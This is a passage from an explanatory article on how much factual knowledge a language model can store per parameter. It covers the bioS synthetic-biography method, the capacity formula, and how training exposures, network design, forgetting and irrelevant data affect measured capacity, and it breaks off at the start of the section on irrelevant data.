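# How irrelevant training data, quantisation and training duration change the effective knowledge capacity of a language model

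## What is knowledge capacity, and how is it measured?

The knowledge capacity of a language model is the largest number of bits of factual information it can store in its parameters, the numbers it learns during training. Because the number of parameters is fixed, the model can state only a limited number of facts without looking them up. Its effective capacity is the number of bits of useful factual information it actually holds after a given training run, with its parameters stored at a given precision, which can be far below the maximum.

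A shortfall in a model's knowledge can have several causes, which call for different remedies. If the training text contains more facts than the parameters can store, only a larger model will help. If the facts would fit but appeared too rarely, longer training may be enough. A model can also lose facts when later training overwrites them or when its parameters are rounded more coarsely. Any of these can lead to a poor quiz score, so to tell them apart, researchers first need a way to measure how much a model has stored.

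### Parameters, loss and bits

These models are transformers, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. A transformer's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Small research models have about a million, and large commercial ones have hundreds of billions or more. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text receive higher probabilities.

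Cross-entropy loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives ten bits. Training software usually uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Summing the loss over the tokens of a sequence, such as a name, gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence.

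A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among K equally likely options takes log₂ K bits. Suppose someone attended one of 300 universities, picked at random. A model with no information about this person can do no better on average than a loss of log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. If the loss after training is 0.2 bits, the weights supply the other 8 bits. Repeating this subtraction for every fact in the training set and adding the results gives the amount of knowledge the model has stored.

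Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Training commonly uses 16 bits. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 (int8), 4 (int4) or just enough to pick one of three values (ternary). A simple scheme finds the largest absolute weight in a block and rounds every weight in the block to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values from minus that size to plus that size. It stores a small integer for each weight and one scale factor for the block. If the largest weight is 0.7, four bits allow integers from −7 to 7 and a spacing of 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. Eight bits allow integers from −127 to 127, and the same weight becomes roughly 0.2315. Post-training quantisation applies this rounding to a finished model. Quantisation-aware training applies it during training, so the model can learn to compensate for the rounding.

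Precision also sets an absolute limit on capacity. If a model has P weights of b bits each, the weights can take at most 2 to the power bP different settings, so they cannot hold more than b bits per parameter, whatever the training method. Measured values are far below 16 bits per parameter, the limit for 16-bit weights.

### Why test scores do not count facts

Benchmark scores don't show how many more facts a larger model holds than a smaller one, because a benchmark is a short list of questions and a model may have stored any number of facts that are not on it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), the study that established the method described below, gives an example. On one benchmark of world knowledge, Meta's LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6 per cent and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 48.9 per cent. The larger model has ten times as many parameters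 and scored 1.3 times as high, but this does not mean that it holds only 1.3 times as many facts. Comparisons between model families are even less reliable, since the families differ in training text as well as in size, and some of the test questions may have appeared in that text.

Ordinary benchmarks also reward skills that need little of a model's capacity. To separate factual recall from these skills, Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Many ask for facts that cannot be worked out by reasoning, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Earlier work had estimated that benchmark capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Across 100 openly available models with known release dates, Li found no such trend for obscure facts; newer models recalled about as many as older models of the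 same size. Accuracy did rise with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91 per cent of the variance across 93 models. This is good evidence that fact storage tracks model size, but a size estimated from a model's score is uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction, which is too coarse to detect a 30 per cent loss of capacity or attribute it to a cause.

Average loss over a text also fails as a measure of knowledge, because it combines tokens that carry facts with tokens that carry none. In a sentence about someone's university, a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" adds to the loss but conveys no facts about the person. One model can therefore have a lower average loss than another because it is much better at predicting easy phrases, even if it is slightly worse at the facts.

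Researchers can avoid these problems by inventing the facts. If a program draws people's birthdays, employers and other attributes at random from lists of known length, researchers know exactly how much information the resulting text contains. Nothing in the text can be guessed from general knowledge, and no copy of it exists on the internet. Researchers can then measure the loss on only the tokens that carry a name or an attribute, and use it to calculate how much the model has stored.

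### The bioS dataset

Allen-Zhu and Li's main collection of synthetic biographies, bioS, contains N people, where N ranges from ten thousand to twenty million. Each person has a distinct name, drawn from 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million possibilities, a randomly chosen pronoun, and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. All of these are independent except the working city, which is always the location of the employer's headquarters and so adds no information.

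| Item | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Working city | fixed by employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

A six-sentence paragraph then describes each person. One example is Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The program has 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the order of the sentences, so it can write about 11 trillion different biographies of the same person. It writes a new one each time that person appears. An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, in any wording, so a thousand exposures to Anya's birthday can come from a thousand different paragraphs.

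Allen-Zhu and Li also built variants of the dataset to check that their results don't depend on these choices. In one, each person has a single biography with fixed wording. In another, the language model LLaMA2 wrote 40 versions of each biography in a more natural style. A third replaces the biographies with strings of random symbols attached to numbered identity fields, which let them vary the number of attributes, the length of the values and the size of the vocabulary one at a time.

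### The capacity formula

For a model trained on bioS, the capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, is

R = [ N · log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N · log₂(S₀ / e^p₂) ] / P

N is the number of people in the dataset and P is the number of trainable parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million. S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes and equals the product of the middle column of the table, about 2.1 × 10¹⁴. The loss on names, p₁, is the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of a person's name and averaged over all N people, with nothing before the name to identify the person. The loss on values, p₂, is calculated the same way over the tokens of the attribute values, given the person's name. Both losses are in nats, so dividing by e^p₂ inside the logarithm subtracts the loss in bits.

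The second term equals N times the difference between 47.6 bits and the remaining loss on the attributes. A model with perfect recall has no loss and scores the full 47.6 bits per person. A model that has learned the list of 300 universities and all the other lists, but has not learned which entries belong to which person, has a loss of 47.6 bits and scores zero. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the formula and points out that partial knowledge also counts. For example, a model that has learned the year of someone's birth but neither the month nor the day scores log₂ 200 = 7.6 of the 16 bits for the date.

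Even a perfect model has some loss on names. Any of the N people might be the subject of a new biography, so the best possible prediction gives each name equal probability and has a loss of log₂ N bits. Each name can therefore add at most log₂(N₀/N) bits to the model's measured knowledge, where N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million. This is the information that distinguishes the names in use from all the possible ones, and it is about 14 bits per name when N is ten thousand but only 4 bits when N is ten million.

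A model with 100 million parameters that stores 2 bits in each holds 200 million bits. Each person's attributes take 47.6 bits. If N, the number of people, is about 3.8 million, each name takes another 5.4 bits, for a total of 53 bits per person. Dividing 200 million by 53 gives about 3.8 million people, which matches the assumed N.

The same model would score lower on a smaller dataset because there would be less to store. One million people amount to about 55 million bits, so even perfect recall gives a ratio of only 0.55. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore report R alongside the maximum ratio, which is what R would be if the model had stored everything in the dataset. When R is low, a value close to this maximum indicates that the dataset was too small to fill the model, while a value far below it indicates that the model failed to store available facts. To find the highest ratio that models can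 reach, experimenters have to vary the number of people and the size of the model together. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later instalment in the same series that uses the biographies to compare network designs, notes that its other tests do not require varying both.

### Why the formula gives a lower bound

The formula uses only the model's predictions, but a counting argument lets us draw a conclusion about the weights from it.

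Let a person's university be drawn at random from 300. Training turns the dataset into one particular setting of the weights, out of some number W of possible settings. If the model's sampling is made deterministic, each setting produces one answer to the question of where this person studied, so across all the datasets that might have been drawn the model can give at most W different answers. A university drawn at random from 300 is among those answers with probability at most W/300. So if the trained model is right with probability q on average, q cannot exceed W/300, and rearranging gives

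log₂ W ≥ log₂(300 · q)

A model that is always right needs at least 8.2 bits of weights. One that is right half the time needs at least 7.2 bits, and one that guesses at random, with q = 1/300, needs none. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that these bounds add up over a long series of independently drawn facts, even when the model is given all the earlier facts while predicting the next one. They then replace the logarithm of the average probability with the average of the logarithm, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the replacement can only lower the bound, which therefore remains valid. The result is the numerator of the capacity ratio, apart from terms that are negligible for large N.

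The proof requires random data. No such bound can exist for one fixed set of facts, because a programmer could write the facts into the model's code, and the weights would not need to store any of them. The theorem therefore concerns an average over all the datasets the random draw could have produced.

The result is a lower bound because the weights must also encode the sentence templates, the spelling of 300 universities and the general shape of a biography, none of which the bioS formula counts. As a measure of the facts themselves, the bound is nearly tight, since for a model with perfect recall it almost equals the fewest bits needed to write the facts down.

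Measured capacity is a minimum in a second sense. The theorem applies to the weights that a given training run produced, and a better run might store more knowledge in the same model. The highest ratio observed so far therefore reflects the training recipe as well as the model.

### Two bits per parameter

For their baseline, Allen-Zhu and Li used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a more modern way of encoding word positions. They trained every model from random weights at 16-bit precision, using only biographies, with 1,000 exposures to each person. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people.

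The peak ratio was at least 2 bits per parameter for both deep, narrow networks and shallow, wide ones, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models whose datasets held at most 1.8 bits per parameter stored nearly all of the data, so as a rule of thumb, storing B bits of facts takes no more than about B/1.8 parameters. At 100 exposures, the peak was only about half as high. Other architectures, including LLaMA and Mistral, also reached close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. So did models trained on the dataset variants, although fixed wording and the LLaMA2 rewrites both lowered the ratio slightly.

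There is less evidence for the largest datasets. For each dataset of two million people or more, the baseline includes only one model size, chosen to land near 2 bits per parameter, because a single run with ten million people took eight and a half days on 64 high-end processors. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Such a model is 14 times larger than any they trained for the baseline, and its training text would have to consist of facts presented a thousand times each.

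A model with a low loss on biographies might complete a familiar sentence about Anya but have no answer when someone asks for her birthday. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their trained models (continued training them briefly) on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked the same questions about the other half, whose facts the models could only have learned from the original biographies. The models answered nearly as well as they completed sentences. Only those right at the edge of their capacity did noticeably worse, with total accuracy lower by a factor of 1.2. This result depends heavily on the varied wording of the biographies. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on fixed-wording biographies can recite the facts but answer almost no questions about them. Such models also score nearly 2 bits per parameter, so the formula alone does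 not guarantee that a model can use its stored facts to answer questions.

A second team, Zhu and colleagues, has since repeated the baseline while testing whether looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times, can store more. They trained GPT-2-style models of 1 million to 40 million parameters on data about 20,000 to 500,000 synthetic people, again with 1,000 exposures. Models with four loops and models with none both reached about 2 bits per parameter. The additional computation improved performance on tasks that require combining facts, but it added no storage. This confirms the original result for small models under the same recipe, and it ties storage to the number of weights rather than to the amount of computation done with them.

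In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check. Instead of sentences, they used bare triples of subject, relation and object, with the object drawn at random. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that gets every fact right, tuned the training settings at length and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. Counting all parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, which had between 1,560 and 49,920 facts. This is close to the result from the biographies, even though the set-up was very different, with far more training and a requirement that every fact be correct. The models were tiny, however, with at most a few hundred thousand parameters.

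Basareh and colleagues argue that transformers store facts much more efficiently than a constant number of bits per parameter would suggest, because the parameters outside the embedding table (the part of the model that holds one row of numbers for each token) had to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. But in their design every entity is a separate token, so the table grows with the dataset. On the largest dataset it held 99 per cent of all parameters, so leaving it out excludes most of the parameters that could store the facts. The choice of which parameters to count also affects the biography results. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the embedding rows for tokens that never occur in their text, which shrinks the smallest standard GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. If they counted the full table, a result of 2 bits per parameter for that model would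 fall to 1.4.

### Random strings and the figure of 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, give a higher and widely cited estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, a figure that changes only modestly with training precision. They wanted to measure memorisation separately from generalisation. This is hard to do with real text, because a model that completes a sentence correctly may have stored that sentence or may have learned enough English to work it out. They therefore trained models on uniformly random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so any prediction better than chance must come from storage. They then added up, over the whole training set, the bits by which the model's predictions beat a uniform guess. As the training set grows, this total rises and then levels off, and the level it reaches is the model's capacity.

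The subtraction is the same as in the biography formula, but the two results, 3.6 bits for random strings and 2 bits for biographies, measure different things. With random strings, every token counts towards the total. With biographies, only the names and attribute values count, although the model also uses capacity to represent the templates and everything else. A random string has one fixed form, and the model only has to continue it from its beginning, whereas it has to produce a fact about Anya in response to her name, in any of the template wordings and whatever sentences came before. The 3.6 bits are closer to a measure of raw storage, and the 2 bits to a measure of facts that the model can look up.

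It is unclear how much each difference contributes, since neither team ran the other's test on its own models. Varied wording is probably not the main cause of the lower capacity, because biographies with fixed wording gave a slightly lower ratio than those with varied wording. The triples of Basareh and colleagues have no wording and still give a ratio near 2. This suggests that the main cause is linking a key to a value, but that is an inference from separate experiments with different models and training schedules.

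Even for random data, measured capacity is not always 3.6 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the Morris method to small two-layer transformers that had to memorise random labels for short inputs, and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random sequences of 100 binary digits, some of which appeared far more often than others. They counted a sequence as memorised, and worth its full 100 bits, once the model predicted 90 per cent of its digits correctly, and counted zero bits for any sequence below that threshold. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but by only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and the loss was still falling slowly when training stopped.

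The finding that capacity grows in proportion to model size is much more reliable than any particular number of bits per parameter. If the dataset, model family and formula stay the same, a drop from 2 bits to 1 is evidence of an effect of training or precision. Between studies, a difference that large may come entirely from the counting method.

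## How many times must a model see a fact before it is stored?

Allen-Zhu and Li found that knowledge capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1 when they shortened training so that each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. They kept the data, the models and the formula the same.

### Exposures, passes and tokens

The length of training can mean the total number of tokens a model processes or the number of exposures each fact receives. Each biography has about 54 words, so giving ten million people 1,000 exposures each takes about 540 billion words, roughly 120 times the length of English Wikipedia. If the total number of words is fixed, doubling the number of people halves the exposures per person.

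In real text, some facts occur far more often than others, so the number of training passes alone doesn't determine how many times a model sees a given fact. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that one pass over Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass over Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, a million times. The founding year of a small museum may occur only once in Wikipedia. After a second pass over Wikipedia, the model would have seen the capital 2,000 times and the founding year twice.

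Even for synthetic data, the number of passes is a poor guide to how often a model has seen a fact. Every paragraph in the main biography dataset is new, so a model sees each fact 1,000 times in less than one pass. The same number of exposures takes 1,000 passes when each biography has fixed wording, and 25 passes when the dataset contains 40 versions of each biography written by LLaMA2.

Nobody can count exposures exactly in a real corpus. An index can count how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs, but *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that it misses copies with a curly quotation mark or a moved line break, so the count is only a minimum. Counting every mention of an entity gives too high a figure, because many mentions leave out the fact in question. Newspapers mention a famous bridge thousands of times without giving the year it opened. Fame therefore adds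 far more exposures to a name than to a date, and Li found this pattern in the answers to his obscure questions. For entities with pages in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73 per cent of the time and the founding year 47 per cent. For entities with pages in five or fewer, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent.

Models also learn facts gradually, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how recall of each test fact varies with the number of matches for it in the training text. It uses models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia.

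### From 100 exposures to 1,000

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, ten times as much training only about doubled the amount of knowledge the networks stored. The same networks stored the missing bits with further training, so the shortfall at 100 exposures reflects slow learning rather than a limit on their capacity.

A larger model can store the same facts with fewer exposures. Storing 200 million bits takes about 100 million parameters at 1,000 exposures, or 200 million parameters at 100. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the larger model needs only about a fifth as much computation to train, although it needs more to run.

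Allen-Zhu and Li also apply the result to rare knowledge, saying that a model stores facts it has seen only 100 times at 1 bit per parameter. That claim is safe only for a dataset in which every fact is equally rare. In a web corpus, rare facts compete with common facts and irrelevant data, and the loss of capacity can be much larger.

Other evidence also suggests that most of the learning happens in the first few hundred exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters that were trained on invented facts during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. This result shows how quickly models learn a limited set of facts, but not how many facts they could store. A model can also choose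 the right option from four without knowing the fact well enough to state it.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that training beyond 1,000 exposures "may not further improve" capacity, but they infer this from the level their models had already reached and did not test longer training. Two other groups did train models for longer.

### Fact capacity against training epochs

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to fit a curve to the number of facts a model stores as training continues. The researchers used real facts from a table of ten million companies, with fields such as founding date, legal representative and registered capital. Their models had 20 million to 500 million parameters and followed the design of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. They trained most of them from scratch to complete a sentence that named a company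 and an attribute. Each epoch, or pass over the training set, showed the model every fact once.

Lu and colleagues defined fact capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model could reproduce at least 95 per cent exactly. To find it, they trained the same model on larger and larger sets until it fell short. For a model of fixed size, capacity followed

C = C* − α · exp(−β · E)

where E is the number of epochs, C* is the capacity the model would approach with unlimited training, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The rate of increase is β(C* − C), so each further epoch closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If 200 epochs closed half of it, for example, 1,000 epochs would leave only 1/32.

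In the experiments, the curve flattened at about 1,000 epochs. Lu and colleagues also gave the model 10 per cent more facts than the fitted C* and trained it for 3,000 epochs, but it still could not memorise them all to the required accuracy. This is the most direct test of whether longer training raises the limit, although it covers one model and depends on the learning rate and other settings being good enough.

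Models trained for fewer than about 35 epochs memorised almost nothing accurately, partly because the definition was strict. Lu and colleagues counted only exact answers as correct and required 95 per cent accuracy, whereas the bit formula also counts partial knowledge. A model may therefore have gained many bits before its fact capacity rises above zero.

Capacity also grew in proportion to model size. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million parameters outside the embedding table correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Lu and colleagues found a similar line for Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, and extended it to estimate that memorising all of it would take 100 epochs and a trillion parameters, or about 67 parameters per fact.

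The estimate is a guide to what 100 exposures can achieve, not a limit on storage. Basareh and colleagues object that Lu and colleagues measured the effect of model size after only 50 to 200 epochs, although capacity in Lu and colleagues' own results kept rising until about 1,000. If the extra training doubled capacity, as it did for the biographies, half a trillion parameters would be enough. The estimate also assumes that a linear trend holds for models more than 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment.

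### Training for up to 40,000 exposures

Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li. Their October 2026 study also found slightly more than 2 bits per parameter on its larger datasets. Each training step used every fact in the dataset, so one step was one exposure per fact. A run succeeded if the model got every fact right for 50 consecutive steps within the 40,000-step limit.

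Their ratio closely matches the biography result, which supports the claim that GPT-2-style models gain little after 1,000 exposures. Long training still mattered for reaching the limit with perfect recall, because the number of steps needed rose steeply as the network approached the smallest width that could store the dataset. In a separate test of deeper networks, the typical successful run with two or more layers used 77 to 91 per cent of the allowed steps, so allowing more steps might have raised the measured capacity of these networks.

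Poor training settings can also look like a storage limit. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update), the models needed to be much wider to store the same facts. Drawing batches at random also caused sudden jumps in the loss that took many steps to undo. If a model fails to store facts after a fixed number of exposures, this is therefore weak evidence about its capacity unless the experimenters have searched for good settings.

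The same study tested facts whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the fact at rank i appears in proportion to 1/i. The rarest of N facts appeared once in each batch and the most common appeared N times. The largest such dataset had 12,480 facts, so its most common fact appeared 12,480 times as often as its rarest. The width needed for perfect recall grew in much the same way as for facts of equal frequency.

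Uneven frequency therefore does not reduce capacity if the rarest facts still appear often enough. In this test, even the rarest fact could receive 40,000 exposures. The experiment does not cover facts that appear only once during training, as the rarest facts in a web corpus may.

### Network design and the speed of learning

Allen-Zhu and Li compared several network designs at both training lengths. A transformer contains attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token's position separately. A standard MLP layer computes V·σ(Wx), where x is the list of numbers at one position, W and V are matrices of weights and σ is a fixed non-linear function. LLaMA and Mistral use a gated version, V(σ(W₁x)·(W₂x)), which multiplies σ(W₁x) by W₂x before applying V.

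After 1,000 exposures, these designs all stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Even GPT-2 without its MLP layers did, so attention layers can store facts too. But after 100 exposures, LLaMA and Mistral stored about 1.3 times less per parameter than GPT-2, even with the best of several learning rates, and removing GPT-2's MLP layers reduced the amount it stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

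To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li changed LLaMA back towards GPT-2 one component at a time. For all but the smallest models, replacing the gated layers with standard ones had the largest effect. They argue that gated layers are less stable to train and so need more time. If so, the design affects how fast a model learns but not how much it can eventually hold. The difference would matter most for moderately rare facts, where they estimate that a factor of 1.3 could mean 70 per cent accuracy instead of 90.

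Basareh and colleagues' results suggest that design can still matter after long training. They repeated their search with OLMo-3, a recent open design that also uses gated layers. For 6,240 facts, it needed a minimum width of only 6, while GPT-2 needed 14.3 on average. Those facts contain 68,780 bits. Even with separate embedding tables for input and output, the OLMo-3 network would have only about 25,500 parameters, or about 2.7 bits per parameter, which exceeds the maximum of 2.3 in the biography experiments. The networks are tiny and differ in more than their gates, but the result is a reason to treat 2 bits per parameter as typical of the designs and training recipes tested so far, not as a law for all transformers.

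### Rewording and repetition

For a given number of exposures, a model usually stores more knowledge when the wording varies than when the same text is repeated. Fixed-wording biographies gave a slightly lower capacity ratio, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the model wasting capacity on memorising each biography's sentence structure.

Varying the wording of a fact adds little to the number of stored bits, and Lu and colleagues found consistent results whether they used one sentence template or several. The larger benefit is that the model can use the fact in a new context. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on two existing models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained further on new facts. After training on repeated statements, their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict. The models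 often gave an approximately right answer but failed to apply the fact precisely or combine it with another. Training on varied examples produced more exact answers to questions that required either skill.

Too much repetition can harm performance. In the experiments of *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating a text word for word improved performance up to about 20 exposures, after which the models overfitted (learned the particular text at the expense of more general use) and performance fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrasing had this advantage only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and it slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. The advantage also depended on batch size. At 256 examples per batch, repeated text did nearly as well as paraphrases on questions that require inference, probably because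 each update then contained more general text, but larger batches barely improved recall of the facts themselves from repeated text.

Stating a fact in reverse does not work as a rewording. Lu and colleagues trained a 41-million-parameter model for 1,000 epochs to name a company's legal representative and to name the company given the representative. Learning both directions for the same companies was about as hard as learning each direction for a different group of companies. Seeing "the head of company A is B" therefore did little or nothing to help the model answer "which company does B head?"

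### How models learn and forget single facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts at each training step, rather than only measuring the total stored after 100 or 1,000 exposures. They resumed training from published intermediate versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different paraphrases, or only once. After each step, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the key words of test sentences.

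Each exposure raised the log probability of the right words within a few steps. The gain then faded as the model trained on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak, the share of the gain that survives falls by about a · log(t₂/t₁), where a is a constant, so each doubling of the time since the peak removes about the same share of the original gain. A model learns a fact when new gains arrive faster than old ones fade.

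Identical passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster. When tested on the original sentence, a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 170 billion tokens had a forgetting constant a of 0.26 for identical passages and 0.20 for paraphrases. By the end of the experiment, the remaining improvement was about the same for both. After 1.5 trillion tokens of training, the constants were closer, at 0.20 and 0.18, and on reworded test sentences they were equal.

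In the same results, the model that had already processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than the version trained on 170 billion. This suggests that longer training adds knowledge by supplying more exposures, without making the model better at learning from each one. The 7-billion-parameter model did gain more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one.

Because the gains fade, the spacing between exposures matters as well as their number. Chang and colleagues hypothesise a "learnability threshold". If the interval between exposures is longer than the time a gain takes to vanish, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. In a corpus of a given size, a fact must therefore appear with some minimum frequency to be learned. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, forgetting was faster and the estimated threshold interval, counted in tokens,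 was dozens of times shorter. They estimated these intervals by extrapolating fitted lines.

Long gaps between exposures to a fact do not always prevent a model from learning it. In the largest of Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000-exposure runs, an average of about ten million paragraphs separated successive biographies of the same person, yet the model stored about 2 bits per parameter. The paragraphs in between all had the same form and trained the same kind of recall, which may have helped.

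Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how that recall develops in a model trained from scratch on biographies. Its progress had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was across the whole population.
2. The loss on attributes then stayed on a plateau, at the level of a model that knows these statistics but nothing about any particular person.
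3. After the plateau, the model gradually learned which attributes belonged to whom.

During the plateau, the model was learning where to find the information it needed to predict a fact. For Anya's university, its attention layers must connect the position of the answer with her name. Until they do, the training signal spreads over irrelevant words and does little to store the fact. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by restarting a model's training and forcing it to use the attention patterns of another model that had already passed the plateau. With these patterns, the plateau disappeared.

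The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Each person appears proportionally less often in a larger population, so the number of exposures per person before the plateau ends must stay roughly constant. This helps explain why a handful of exposures can leave almost no usable knowledge in a new model. A model that has already learned to connect names with attributes does not have to go through the plateau again for each new person.

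If some people appear more often than others, the model can develop this connection on them and then use it for everyone. In Zucchet and colleagues' runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest when the frequency of the person ranked i was proportional to 1/i^a, with a between 0.6 and 0.8. But the model then learns the rare people more slowly. Training first on a small group and then on the whole population, with equal frequencies, left more knowledge in the final model than a fixed distribution did. Frequency differences can therefore help in a short run, although they made little difference to Basareh and colleagues' models, which had ample training time.

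Further training can also erase facts a model has already stored. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on biographies of new people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. New facts probably overwrite old ones in the MLP layers, because the attention patterns hardly changed and a small network without attention showed the same behaviour. Lu and colleagues also found that facts learned later displaced earlier ones. Slow learning or a lack of capacity would not explain such losses.

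### Do newer models hold more facts at the same size?

Commercial developers have generally trained newer models on more tokens than older ones of the same size. If the extra training filled unused capacity, the newer models should recall more obscure facts. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* offers indirect evidence by comparing models released between September 2023 and June 2026.

Li sorted the questions into seven grades using six reference models of increasing strength. A question belongs to the third grade, for instance, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh grade contains questions that all six get wrong. Accuracy A, averaged over the grades, follows A = 0.159 · log₁₀ N + β, where N is the number of parameters in billions and β is a constant. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. Solving for N gives an estimate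 of a model's undisclosed parameter count from its accuracy.

These estimates are sensitive to the choice of questions and the scoring rule. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found ambiguous or incorrect questions in the first version of the study, and a scoring rule in the code that contradicted the paper. Correcting both reduced the estimates for the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since removed many faulty questions and changed the scoring. The revised estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

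Li's finding that newer models recall about as many obscure facts as older ones of the same size is better supported. After adjusting for size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If factual recall had improved as fast as general capability per parameter, the rise would have been about 1.3 points per month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis on the first version's data, adjusting for developer and model family and using both scoring rules, and also found no meaningful improvement.

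Longer training has therefore probably not greatly increased the number of obscure facts that recent models store. This doesn't rule out an effect, because Li used release date rather than the number of training tokens. Newer models also differ in what text they were trained on and in how often they decline to answer, which is scored the same as not knowing the fact.

The flat trend is nevertheless to be expected if how often a model sees a fact matters more than how much text it trains on. Extra text adds to a model's knowledge of an obscure person only if it mentions that person. Li's results from questions about 345 computer scientists fit this explanation. At most 15 per cent of the models recognised any given researcher with fewer than 50 citations. Citation counts were only a rough guide, however. Many models recognised some researchers with a few hundred citations because their names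 were attached to popular software, which tutorials and documentation mention repeatedly.

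## How much does irrelevant text reduce what a model retains?

Irrelevant training text can interfere with what a model learns from useful text. In the worst case that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, adding irrelevant biographies to the training data cut the knowledge the model stored from the useful ones by a factor of 20, even though it saw the useful ones just as often.

Irrelevant data is training text that does not contain the facts being measured. *Physics of Language Models* calls it junk data and gives a random product's serial number as an example of web content that a model does not need to learn. Knowledge-rich sources, such as Wikipedia, make up only a small part of a typical training set. The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that comes from the knowledge-rich source.

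### One useful biography in eight

The experiment uses two sets of invented people. Biographies of the useful set, which has between 50,000 and a million people, make up one eighth of the training tokens. The other seven eighths describe people from a second set of 100 million. The same program writes both sets of biographies from the same templates and lists of universities, employers and cities, so the wording of a biography does not indicate which set its subject belongs to. Only knowledge about the useful set counts towards the capacity ratio.

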